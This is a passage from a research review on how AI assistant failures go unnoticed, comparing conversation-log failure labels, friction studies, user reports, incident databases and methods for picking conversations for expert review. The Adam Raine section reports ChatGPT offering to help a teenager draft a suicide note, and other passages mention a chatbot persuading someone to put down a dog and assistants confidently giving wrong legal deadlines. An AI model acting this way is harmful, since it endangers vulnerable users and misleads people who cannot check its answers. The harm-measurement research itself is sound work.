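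The walkaway was the most common type, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Each of these three appeared in more conversations than visible failure did. Opus used the mystery label only ten times, so the other seven types cover almost everything it classified as an invisible failure. The walkaway makes this coverage easier to achieve, because it is broad enough to fit most conversations that end without a clear solution.

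### Problems with the 79% figure

About 63% of the conversations had only one message from the user. Someone who writes only once can't react within the chat, so a failure counts as invisible however annoyed the person was. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%. The 50% figure is still high, and it is a better estimate of how often people stay silent when they have a chance to react.

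Counting walkaways as failures also treats silence as evidence. Someone who gets a good enough recipe may close the window without replying, just like someone who gives up. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models with user reactions, warns that a lack of feedback doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked the answer, and that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

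The definition of a walkaway requires an unresolved goal, but this is hard for models to judge. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on this type in just 49% of conversations (kappa 0.16) when they read only the transcripts. Kappa rose to 0.81 when they read the signal reports. The reports probably gave both models the same cue, such as a tag for abandoning the conversation, without making it any clearer whether the user was satisfied.

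*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which inferred satisfaction from software developers' prompts, handled this uncertainty better. It used a "cannot judge" label when, for example, a developer pasted in a new error without comment or switched to an unrelated question. A similar label for silent endings would probably have given Potts and Sudhof a lower, more defensible failure rate.

Their sample also leaves out adversarial chats and immediate refusals, so the 63% covers only part of the traffic. Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, a company in this area, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary monitoring misses a lot. But they have published their data and code, so anyone could recount the failures without the walkaway.

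### The same prompts on newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are now very old, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four newer models answer the same prompts (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6). The failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the newer models.

Such a large fall is believable, but Opus 4.6 was again the judge. In the main study, it judged much weaker models, which Potts and Sudhof consider an advantage. In the rerun, it judged its own answers and those of models about as capable as itself. If Opus wrongly answers that tenants have thirty days to respond, it may also approve that answer when judging. The true rate for the newer models could therefore be higher.

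Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the pattern persists as models improve. But no user saw the new answers, so the rerun can't show how often people notice mistakes, though it is good evidence that models make fewer of them.

The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main study. Nearly all visible and mixed failures must come from conversations with several turns, where they make up half of the failures. That implies about 26,000 failures in longer conversations and 36,000 in single-message ones, a failure rate of roughly 57% for the latter. Potts and Sudhof don't explain why the rate in the rerun sample is 15 points lower. The gap is another reason not to treat 63% as precise.

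The first-stage signals show what changed between the original answers and Sonnet's:

| Signal | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 3.7% | 0% |
| Answered without a needed clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Made a silent assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Gave more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

Silent assumptions became only about a third less common. Many are harmless, such as a guess that the user wants American spelling, but a wrong guess about which court's rules apply can lead to someone losing their home. Counting silent assumptions doesn't separate the harmless ones from the harmful ones, so the count would also need a stakes label.

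### Failures by subject

Potts and Sudhof also labelled the subject of each conversation, using 52 primary domains, and compared how often each type of failure occurred in each one. Their measure, positive pointwise mutual information, uses this ratio:

observed share of a domain and a type together / (share of the domain × share of the type)

For example, if translation accounts for 10% of cases and the confidence trap for 20%, the two should coincide in 2% of cases by chance. If they coincide in 4%, the ratio is 2, so confidence traps are twice as common in translation as in cases overall.

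Silent mismatches were most strongly linked to creative writing, where the assistant can easily write a good story that isn't the one the user had in mind. Confidence traps and contradictions were more typical of subjects with factual answers. Visible failures were most strongly linked to software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users and to code being easy to check. The walkaway wasn't especially common in any subject.

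Subjects with few visible failures may be a cause for concern, and this is probably the most useful result for finding harm. A low complaint rate is fairly good news in software development, where people usually notice broken code, but in legal advice it could just mean that people can't tell when the advice is wrong.

But the published comparison covers only the ten most common domains, which include creative writing, education, translation and gaming. None is specifically about law, medicine or money, though "lifestyle" may include some health questions. The ratio also exaggerates differences when the counts are small, and the contrasts are weaker in the plain percentages in Potts and Sudhof's appendix. Their data could show how failures in legal conversations compare with the rest, but there may be too few conversations about the subjects with the most serious consequences for a reliable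 answer.

### Friction and recovery

Friction is easier to observe than failure because it leaves traces in the conversation, such as a correction or a repeated request. Shao and colleagues found some in 49.7% of their Claude conversations and had a model identify where it came from:

| Source | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Both sides, typically a vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% |
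| The model | 38.6% |
| The user | 19.4% |

The user's share of the friction comes almost entirely from requests with too little detail. Most of the model's share comes from things it couldn't do. Only 8.3% of all friction, or about 4% of all conversations, comes from the model making something up (hallucination). These figures leave out hallucinations that cause no friction, such as an invented deadline that nobody questions, so they don't measure the overall hallucination rate.

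In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to fix the problem. About half corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied missing material, and 22.3% reworded their request. Some approaches ended well more often than others:

| What the user did | Conversations with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler answer | 80.3% |
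| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| All direct repairs | 61.8% |

Rewording tended to work less well. When users changed only the language of a request, 19.8% of outcomes were unproductive, and when they tried again without an image, 40.4% were.

These figures don't show that challenging an assistant makes it give better answers. People who can challenge its reasoning probably know more about the subject and would recognise a good answer. The 76.8% for factual errors covers only errors that someone noticed and corrected.

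Productive friction was common in software debugging, hardware development, brand design and music. A third of the topics (33.0%) had both a lot of friction and a high share of productive friction, and they accounted for 40.8% of the consequential and high-stakes tasks. Shao and colleagues conclude that productive friction is concentrated in high-stakes, non-routine work. That comparison is weak because it compares a share of topics with a share of tasks. If those topics contain more tasks than average, they could also account for 40.8% of the trivial tasks.

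Productive friction can also hide a harmful failure. Suppose the tenant had spent six turns asking for a firmer tone and finally got it. A labeller would probably call that friction productive, even though the letter still had the wrong deadline.

The 49.7% friction rate and the 63% failure rate don't show that Claude goes wrong less often than the older models in WildChat, because friction isn't the same as failure and the samples differ. Shao and colleagues studied Claude conversations in all languages from spring 2026, while Potts and Sudhof studied English conversations with models from 2023 and early 2024. The WildChat conversations are also much shorter, which leaves less room for friction, and the two studies used different prompts and labelling models. Even if both rates came from the same conversations, the share with both friction and failure could be anywhere from 12% to 50%.

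### What users say about the outcome

Another approach is to ask users what they wanted and whether they got it. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this and tested it with 26 college students over two weeks. After a ChatGPT conversation, students could submit a link to it, their purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers read the 194 usable conversations alongside the notes. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that it hadn't met the student's goal.

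The average rating was 4.19, but about 23% of the conversations failed. Only 12 conversations were rated 1 or 2, so a company that investigated only those would have missed at least 33 of the 45 failures.

One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The transcript looked productive, but the student wrote in a note that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate and mentioned faulty citations. A reviewer could have found the bad citations by looking them up, but nothing in the student's behaviour would have prompted them to.

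Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues take this as a sign that long conversations often reflect difficulty rather than engagement. Part of the difference could also arise because a longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to make a mistake and the student more chances to notice one.

The ratings also depended on what had gone wrong:

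| Problem | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| The assistant misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction with no clear cause | 11 | 3.18 |
| Factual error or invention | 7 | 3.57 |
| No failure | 149 | 4.54 |

Students judged wasted time more harshly than false information. Seven factual errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense because students get annoyed when a tool keeps misunderstanding them, while a wrong answer can still look helpful.

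Users can't report errors they never discover. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that seven is probably a lower bound for factual errors. In this system, the tenant might write "got my letter, very helpful" and give it a 5. The students also chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked them to leave out anything sensitive or private. The 23% is therefore a failure rate for conversations that students found worth reporting, and the sample probably has few conversations like the tenant's.

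### Skilled users and visible failures

Whether a failure becomes visible also depends on the user's skill with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sampled about 27,000 English conversations from WildChat-4.8M, about 1,000 from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. Removing two large groups of near-identical chats left 20,969. A model sorted users into four skill levels based on behaviour such as refining a request or questioning an answer, and the two-stage method identified the failures.

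The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But 59% of the skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. These numbers follow from the published percentages:

| Per 100 conversations | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 24 | 64 |
| Visible failures | 3 | 38 |
| Invisible failures | 21 | 14 |

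The least skilled users have more failures that nobody mentions than the most skilled users do, even though they bring much easier tasks. Their tasks averaged 1.5 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 3.1 for the most skilled. A company that relied on complaints would find about 13 times as many failures among the most skilled users as among the least skilled, and might decide to help the most skilled first.

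The link between skill and visible failures follows partly from the definitions. The model judged people as skilled partly because they questioned and corrected the assistant, and those reactions also make a failure visible. Potts and Sudhof tried to separate the effects by controlling statistically for task complexity, conversation length and subject. Skill still predicted both success and visible failures, but the overlap in definitions remains. The study also does not independently confirm their earlier results, because it uses the same failure labels and some of the same conversations.

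In the statistical model, failures on more complex tasks were also less likely to be visible. A mistake in a long contract is presumably harder to spot than one in a short email, so complaints may be least reliable as a sign of failure when the work is hardest to check.

Potts and Sudhof measured people's skill with AI, not their knowledge of the subject. A tenant who writes good prompts and asks for revisions may still not know that a summons sets its own deadline. Encouraging people to push back will therefore help most where they can recognise a bad answer.

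### Signals of harm and signals of inconvenience

This table shows what each signal would probably record for the tenant's conversation:

| Signal | Likely result | What it mostly finds |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | High, or none | Strong feelings |
| Satisfaction classifier | Good | Reactions in the next message |
| Friction | None | Delays and misunderstandings |
| Potts and Sudhof's labels | Confidence trap, if the models notice the date | Errors, unmet needs and silent endings |
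| User's account | Success | Problems that the user noticed |
| Expert review | Wrong deadline | Errors that take knowledge to spot |

The first three signals and the user's account depend on the user noticing that something is wrong, so they are better at finding inconvenience than harm. In the expected-harm identity, a failure does damage only if the user acts on it, and users who notice a wrong deadline in a letter are much less likely to send it. Complaints therefore over-represent failures whose harm users can still avoid.

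Someone who asks for help in a crisis and gets a useless answer may know at once that the assistant has failed and may still come to harm. A complaint about a dangerous answer is worth reading even if the person who complained is safe, because the next user may not spot the problem. But a low complaint rate isn't good evidence that an assistant is safe in a subject where users can't check its answers.

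Among Potts and Sudhof's types, the confidence trap is most closely connected to harm, because the user leaves with a false belief. A death spiral is more frustrating but usually less dangerous, since the user knows that the assistant isn't helping. The total of 63% also includes silent mismatches in short stories and people who may just have finished reading. A company looking for harm would do better to count confidence traps in high-stakes conversations than to track the overall failure rate.

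Expert review is the best way to confirm such cases. A housing lawyer with the summons could find the tenant's wrong deadline in a minute, but lawyers can't read millions of conversations. Experts also disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians sometimes did about answers to people in crisis. A practical compromise is to have a model flag possible errors in high-stakes conversations. Experts would then read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, to estimate what the model misses.

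Asking users again later would also help. The tenant would report a success on the day of the conversation, but a month later, after missing the court's deadline, could report the harm the letter had caused.

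## What incident databases add

A conversation log usually ends before anyone finds out whether a mistake did damage. Incident databases collect reported cases in which an AI system hurt someone or nearly did, so they include outcomes that logs leave out, such as a lost court case or a death. But their entries contain little about what the user was doing, and the databases don't show how many similar conversations ended well.

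### How a harm becomes a database entry

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on human editors. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the rules for them, which come down to four steps:

1. Someone submits a public source, such as a news article or a court filing, and the editors save its text as a report.
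2. The editors check that the source describes a specific event with harm or near harm, and that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI.
3. They search for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, they attach the report to it. Otherwise they create a new incident with its own number.
4. They write a title and a description of about 500 characters, choose a date, and tag who built the system, who used or operated it, who suffered the harm and which systems played a part.

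The editors don't decide whether an allegation is true, so an entry is a record of what public sources claim.

Suppose the tenant with the court summons sends the letter, misses the deadline and loses the home. The case would probably pass the second step, but only if a public source described it, such as a local newspaper article. The editors can also accept the tenant's own social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. If a friend corrects the date before the tenant sends the letter, the case normally stays out because nobody acted on the error. If the tenant never connects losing in court with the wrong deadline, there will be nothing to submit.

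These rules exclude most of the failures that researchers find in logs. The editors look for a consequence, such as someone relying on a chatbot's false answer or suffering psychological injury, so a false answer by itself isn't an incident.

### What the three main databases record

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has people review its entries. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became a public resource. It accepts controversies as well as harms. AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm, or where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*.

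The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards based only on news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, where harm happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Another model fills in the details from three articles.

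This table compares the fields relevant to a usage-context taxonomy. The AIAAIC column relies on an older description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 | More than 1,000 entries in the older description | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in December 2026 |
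| Task | Free-text description | No filter for the user's task | The system's technical function, such as "content generation" |
| Setting | Operator and systems involved | Location, industry, technology | Country, industry |
| User | Harmed group, such as "elderly scam victims" | No filter for the user's situation | Broad groups, such as children or workers |
| Outcome | Description; extra harm labels on some entries | Impacts | Type of harm |

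The OECD's total is much larger partly because its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes warnings. Of 17 entries from 4 and 5 December 2026, 11 were listed as hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6 and a plan for a humanoid robot. Two of the 17 covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

None of the three databases records the task or the user's situation well enough to match a scheme for sorting conversations. The OECD has a field for the "AI system task", but "content generation" covers both a romance scam with fake photos and a copied dress design, and would presumably cover the tenant's letter too. A harmed group such as "elderly scam victims" comes closest to describing the user's situation, but it doesn't show whether the person was ill, in debt or alone.

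Extra labels help more with severity than with the task. Some entries in the AI Incident Database also have labels for the sector, the type of harm and whether the harm fell unequally on different groups. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), only 214 of more than 750 incidents had the detailed harm labels at the time. The MIT AI Risk Repository now uses a model to score the severity of incidents in ten categories of harm. These scores could be useful because severity is the hardest part of the expected-harm identity to get from logs, but the model bases them on press reports.

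The AI Incident Database is the best of the three for matching because it keeps the text of its sources. A model could read those reports and label them with the same facets researchers use for conversations, but the labels would depend on what the journalist chose to include. An article about an eviction might mention that the tenant had lost a job, but probably not whether the tenant had told the assistant about it.

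### The 499 generative AI incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which they judged generative AI to be at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automated and has a broader definition of an incident.

For each incident, two researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

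| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 301 | 60% |
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Improper use, such as unchecked professional work | 23 | 5% |
| **Development and evaluation** | 118 | 24% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| **Design**, such as how developers collect data | 112 | 22% |
| **Release** | 9 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can have several failures.

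Impersonation or identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 cases, followed by political manipulation with 95. Many of these incidents involved deepfakes, such as fake videos of politicians or cloned voices used to ask for money. Most of the harm therefore fell on people who hadn't used the AI. In many cases of malicious use, the AI did what its user wanted, so those cases aren't harmful failures of an assistant.

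Hallucination was the failure most often linked to user harm. But some hallucination cases harmed other people, as when lawyers filed court documents with invented information. Li and colleagues label such cases as both hallucination and improper use, because the AI invented the material and the lawyer didn't check it.

The finding that harm mostly falls on others depends partly on the kind of AI. Li and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Velázquez and colleagues (2024), who used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. The way Li and colleagues coded harms may also have contributed, because it favours harm to society over harm to one user. When an incident had more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, and judged severity partly by the size of the group affected.

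They also assumed the worst when a report didn't establish what had happened. In one case, a chatbot convinced someone to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether the decision was wrong, but the researchers coded it as wrong. This is a reasonable way to map possible harms, but it makes the counts less reliable as a record of actual damage.

Harm that builds up slowly is almost absent from the 499 incidents, with over-reliance and addiction appearing once each. But Sharma and colleagues found signs of heavy reliance in thousands of Claude conversations, though heavy reliance isn't itself proof of harm. Li and colleagues expect databases to miss slow harms because both of their sources define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be "sudden".

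### RealHarm and the company's point of view

The study of 499 incidents covers images, video and audio as well as text. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) focused on chatbots and other text-based systems in *RealHarm*. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept 68 conversations. For each one, there had to be credible evidence that it took place, all or much of the text had to be public, and the exchange had to be potentially harmful to the organisation that ran the chatbot.

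Their online summary of *RealHarm* divides the problems into nine hazard categories:

| Hazard | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | 33% |
| Replies that don't fit the conversation | 12% |
| Users disrupting how the system operates | 10% |
| Conduct that damages the brand | 9% |
| Unsettling interactions | 9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 8% |
| Criminal conduct | 7% |
| Violence and toxicity | 7% |
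| Bad guidance to a vulnerable person | 5% |

The paper itself has a tenth category for privacy violations.

Le Jeune and colleagues report a share for misinformation that is three times as large as hallucination's share in the study of 499 incidents. They left out deepfakes, which make up much of the 499 incidents, and their percentages are shares of hazard labels rather than of incidents, so the difference doesn't mean that chatbots had become less truthful.

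The results depend more on the company's point of view than on the categories. Damage to the organisation's reputation was the main harm in 87% of cases, legal liability in 11% and financial loss in 2%. Severity is also judged by the effect on the organisation, so a rude reply that made international news would rank high, while a problem that a user reported and the company ignored would rank low. On that scale, the tenant's lost home would count as minor unless the press or a court took an interest. The 5% figure for vulnerable people is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots harm them.

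RealHarm's advantage over the three databases is that it keeps the conversations. Someone could label all 68 by task, stakes and situation in an afternoon. The sample is too small to show which contexts are most dangerous, but researchers can use it to test whether a detection method works on real cases. Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems. Commercial content filters caught only 10% to 50% of the unsafe conversations, partly because a filter can't recognise a false statement without access to the facts. A filter designed to detect insults or threats would not flag the tenant's polite letter.

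### Harms that people describe on Reddit

Newspapers never cover most people who suffer harm. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such people on Reddit, where most users are anonymous. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a small Google model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. They didn't include comments.

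The model then built 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, almost the reverse of the pattern in the 499 incidents. The largest category was user frustration, at 45%, and it is mostly friction. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies came next at 16%, then psychological distress at 14%.

Some of these cases would never appear in the press and would barely show up in a company's logs. One person had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, then deleted the chats and the account, and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. About 8,500 posts described grief after a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model. That distress began after the last conversation with the old model, so labelling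 those conversations wouldn't reveal it.

The 575,000 figure counts posts, not harmed people. Some posts express only anxiety about what AI might do, and one person can post many times. The filter also accepted many irrelevant posts. Two researchers checked 50 accepted posts and 50 rejected ones, and the published scores imply that 35 of the accepted posts and one of the rejected ones were about harm from AI. If that rate holds throughout, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts aren't about harm from AI.

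The filter probably also missed more than the paper suggests. Rowe and colleagues report that it found 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure weights accepted and rejected posts equally, although the filter rejected about nine times as many as it accepted. If one in 50 rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80% of them. The check found only one missed post, which is too little evidence for a precise estimate.

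Rowe and colleagues labelled who suffered the harm, who used the AI and how serious the post's writer considered it, but not the user's task. The label for who used the AI was right only 67% of the time. Other researchers could add a task label, though the public version of the data will contain only summaries of the posts. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public. People who don't realise that the assistant misled them can't post about it, and user ratings miss these cases for the same reason.

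### A harm that built up over many conversations

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. According to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), he had repeatedly confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, which at one point offered to help him draft a suicide note. His family found the chats after his death and sued OpenAI. Seven other plaintiffs later sued the company over how ChatGPT had responded to people in sensitive situations.

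The case shows why neither logs nor incident entries are enough on their own. A labeller that read each chat separately could have flagged the suicidal thoughts, but would have missed how often he had raised them before and what happened afterwards. The public learned of the connection only because the family had access to the chats. The death alone doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, and the account of the chats above is not a court's finding.

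An incident database has the opposite problem, because it would reduce a series of conversations to a single entry. Atherton and McGregor allow for repeated harmful interactions and ongoing episodes, so a case like this can qualify. But the editors would still have to give it one date, such as the day of the death or the first documented harm, and describe it in a paragraph. The entry wouldn't show how many conversations there were or when the assistant could still have helped. Logs from people who reported harm, such as those in the study of delusional spirals, do show how the conversations unfolded.

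### Dividing incidents by usage

An incident count alone doesn't give an incident rate, because it leaves out the amount of use that produced the incidents. In air travel, use is measured in passenger miles, and according to the AI Incident Database's website, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For AI assistants, by contrast, nobody outside the companies knows the amount of use.

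An obvious remedy is to take the denominator from published usage shares. Suppose an assistant has a billion conversations a year. All the figures in this example are invented, and the table shows only four of its uses:

| Context | Share of use | Reported incidents | Incidents per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 2% | 40 | 200 |
| Health | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Coding | 40% | 20 | 5 |
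| Legal papers | 1% | 10 | 100 |

Legal papers rank last by number of incidents but second after adjusting for usage.

The new ranking is still unreliable, for the same reason as a failure rate based on complaints: the share of harms that people report can differ between contexts. Dividing the reported incidents by that share gives the actual harms:

| Context | Share of harms reported | Actual harms | Harms per 100 million conversations |
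|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10% | 400 | 2,000 |
| Health | 1% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Coding | 2% | 1,000 | 250 |
| Legal papers | 0.5% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

After dividing by usage, legal papers rank first by a wide margin and emotional support drops to third. That could still be the wrong order of priority if the harms in emotional support include deaths and most of those in legal papers are late fees. Dividing by usage corrects for how common each context is, but not for severity or uneven reporting.

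Reporting is uneven partly because the press pays more attention to some harms than others. A teenager's death is far more likely to make national news than a tenant's missed deadline. Attention also changes over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, while others faded or came and went.

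Lawsuits have a similar effect, since one well-known case can prompt other families to look through old chats and find a lawyer. The number of plaintiffs against OpenAI doesn't show how common harm is, because most affected families probably never sue.

Incident databases are especially misleading about legal errors. If a lawyer cites a case that an AI assistant invented, the other side or the judge may catch it, and the court's response becomes public. But if a tenant without a lawyer misses a deadline because an assistant got the date wrong, the court record may show only that the tenant didn't answer. The databases will therefore contain many more of the lawyers' mistakes, even if the tenants' are more common and more damaging.

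Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reports to be overrepresented, and harm to marginalised groups to be underrepresented. They add that coverage depends on how much time the editors have. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incidents from May to July 2026. By mid-November, the incident numbers had risen by another 210. AI may have done more harm in those months, but the editors may also have worked through more reports.

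Dividing incident counts by usage figures introduces further errors. The usage figures usually describe one company's product over a few weeks, while incident databases cover many products and years. The categories may not match either, because "health" in a news database can include a hospital's scanning software as well as questions to a chatbot. Limiting the usage figures to work conversations would add to the error by removing private health questions from the denominator but leaving the resulting injuries in the incident count.

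Better usage data alone won't fix the ranking. The company in the example would also need to know what share of the harm people report, which is 0.5% for legal papers and 10% for emotional support. Follow-up surveys could supply those shares if they also asked users whether they had told anyone about the harm.

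## Which classification finds the most harmful failures

A company whose experts could read every conversation wouldn't need a classification to find harmful failures. Most companies can afford to read only a tiny share, so they need to know where to look. Five questions help to judge a scheme for this purpose:

- How much does the rate of harmful failures differ between slices?
- How many harmful failures will reviewers find if they read a fixed number of conversations?
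- Do different labellers put the same conversation in the same slice?
- Is there a category for harms that are rare but serious?
- Does knowing the slice help someone fix the problem?

The second question is the most direct test of a scheme. The answer depends on a slice's lift, which is its rate of harmful failures divided by the overall rate:

lift = share of all harmful failures in the slice / share of all conversations in the slice

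failures found = conversations read × overall rate × lift

A slice with a lift of 1 is no better than a random sample.

### An example with 10,000 conversations

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful failures. This table sorts the conversations by task and by stakes, then picks out the high-stakes ones in which the user shows signs of distress. All the figures are invented.

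| Slice | Conversations | Harmful failures | Rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: writing | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Task: information | 4,000 | 38 | 0.95% | 0.95 |
| Task: guidance | 2,000 | 22 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Stakes: high | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| Stakes: other | 9,000 | 50 | 0.56% | 0.56 |
| High stakes with signs of distress | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15 |

Reviewers who read 1,000 conversations would find about 10 harmful failures in a random sample, 11 in the guidance slice and 50 in the high-stakes slice. If they could read only 200, they would find about two in the guidance slice, 10 in a random selection from the high-stakes slice and 30 in the slice with signs of distress.

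Half of the harmful failures are still outside the high-stakes slice, where reviewers would have to read about 180 conversations to find one.

The example also assumes perfect labels. Suppose the labeller catches 80% of the high-stakes conversations and wrongly labels 5% of the others as high-stakes. The high-stakes slice would then have 1,250 conversations and about 42 harmful failures, so reading 1,000 of them would find about 34 failures instead of 50. That is still about three times as many as reading the best task slice would find.

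### Why explained variance misleads

Statisticians often judge a label by how much of the variation in an outcome it explains. For harmful failures, the formula is:

share explained = Σ qᵢ(rᵢ − r)² / (r(1 − r))

Here *qᵢ* is a slice's share of conversations, *rᵢ* is its failure rate and *r* is the overall rate. In the example, stakes explain 1.8% of the variance and tasks explain 0.003%. One of these labels finds almost five times as many failures as the other, but both percentages are so small that they could make both labels look useless.

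Explained variance is low because it measures how well a label predicts the outcome of each conversation, and 95% of high-stakes conversations are fine. Even if all 100 harmful failures were in the high-stakes slice, stakes would explain only 9% of the variance, which is the maximum for any label that marks a slice of that size.

Cramér's V, a common measure of association, has the same problem. For a yes-or-no outcome, its square is the share explained, so V for stakes in the example is 0.13. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat values below 0.2 as weak. That cutoff is reasonable in their study, where about a fifth of conversations were high-risk, but applying it to an outcome that affects 1% of conversations would mean discarding a very useful label.

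### The nearest thing to a head-to-head test

No published study appears to have sorted the same conversations by task, stakes, situation and demographics, then counted the harmful failures that each scheme would find. The study of health advice by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella comes closest because it has the purpose of each question, the user's age and gender, and some information about the user's circumstances. The table shows how strongly three of these were related to whether Gemini rated an answer high-risk:

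| Label | Cramér's V | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the question | 0.26–0.36 | 7–13% |
| Age | 0.12 or less | 1.4% or less |
| Gender, in Nigeria | 0.21 | 4% |
| Gender, in the other three countries | No clear difference | – |

Purpose was clearly the best of these labels. Between 40% and 48% of questions about managing a condition were high-risk, about twice the overall rate. The label was also fairly reliable. On 100 messages, agreement between the model and one of the researchers had a kappa of 0.78, though it was 0.60 on the 25 messages from Nigeria.

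In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's health conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. A company that looked only at the purpose of questions could have missed this gap. But the conversations came from only 159 people, so a few heavy users could account for much of the difference.

To study the effect of users' circumstances, the researchers had a model collect lasting facts, such as illnesses and medicines, from each user's earlier conversations. Gemini then rated 5,657 conversations again using these profiles, and changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. The biggest change was in fitness and lifestyle coaching, where the high-risk share rose from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country. For example, an exercise plan can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the user recently had surgery.

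The instructions allow the same one-point deduction for vulnerable users as in *Safe for Whom?*, which may explain part of this effect. The average score fell by only 0.58 to 0.73 points, so that rule could account for much of the drop. It can't by itself explain why 12.5% to 14.9% of conversations lost three points or more.

These results don't show how well a situation label would work for choosing conversations to review, because the profile changed only how conversations were rated, not how they were grouped. But the same data provide a rough test. Conversations from users who had already disclosed something relevant were more often high-risk, even when Gemini didn't see the profile. In Nigeria, 38.3% of them were high-risk, compared with 20.6% of all health conversations, and in Brazil the figures were 26.1% and 22.3%. This is weak evidence for situation labels, because these conversations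 came later in each user's history and most of the newer ChatGPT models in the study gave risky answers more often.

Age also mattered more once Gemini had the profiles. Conversations from users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk group as those from users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the illnesses, medicines and distress that older users had disclosed. If they are right, age is a rough substitute for a situation label.

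Ojewale and colleagues also sorted one set of conversations both by type of request and by topic. Among types of request with at least ten conversations, failure rates ranged from 11.5% for planning and advice to 32% for coding. Among topics, they ranged from zero for career questions to 31.6% for academic research. With only 45 failures in 194 conversations, neither set of differences is statistically significant. The failures were unmet goals that students noticed, which may have little to do with harm.

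### What small slices can show

Crossing labels can concentrate failures, as in the slice with high stakes and distress, but it also leaves fewer conversations in each slice. Suppose reviewers read 20 conversations in a slice and find three harmful failures. The failure rate in this sample is 15%, and the Wilson method, which Sharma and colleagues also used, gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

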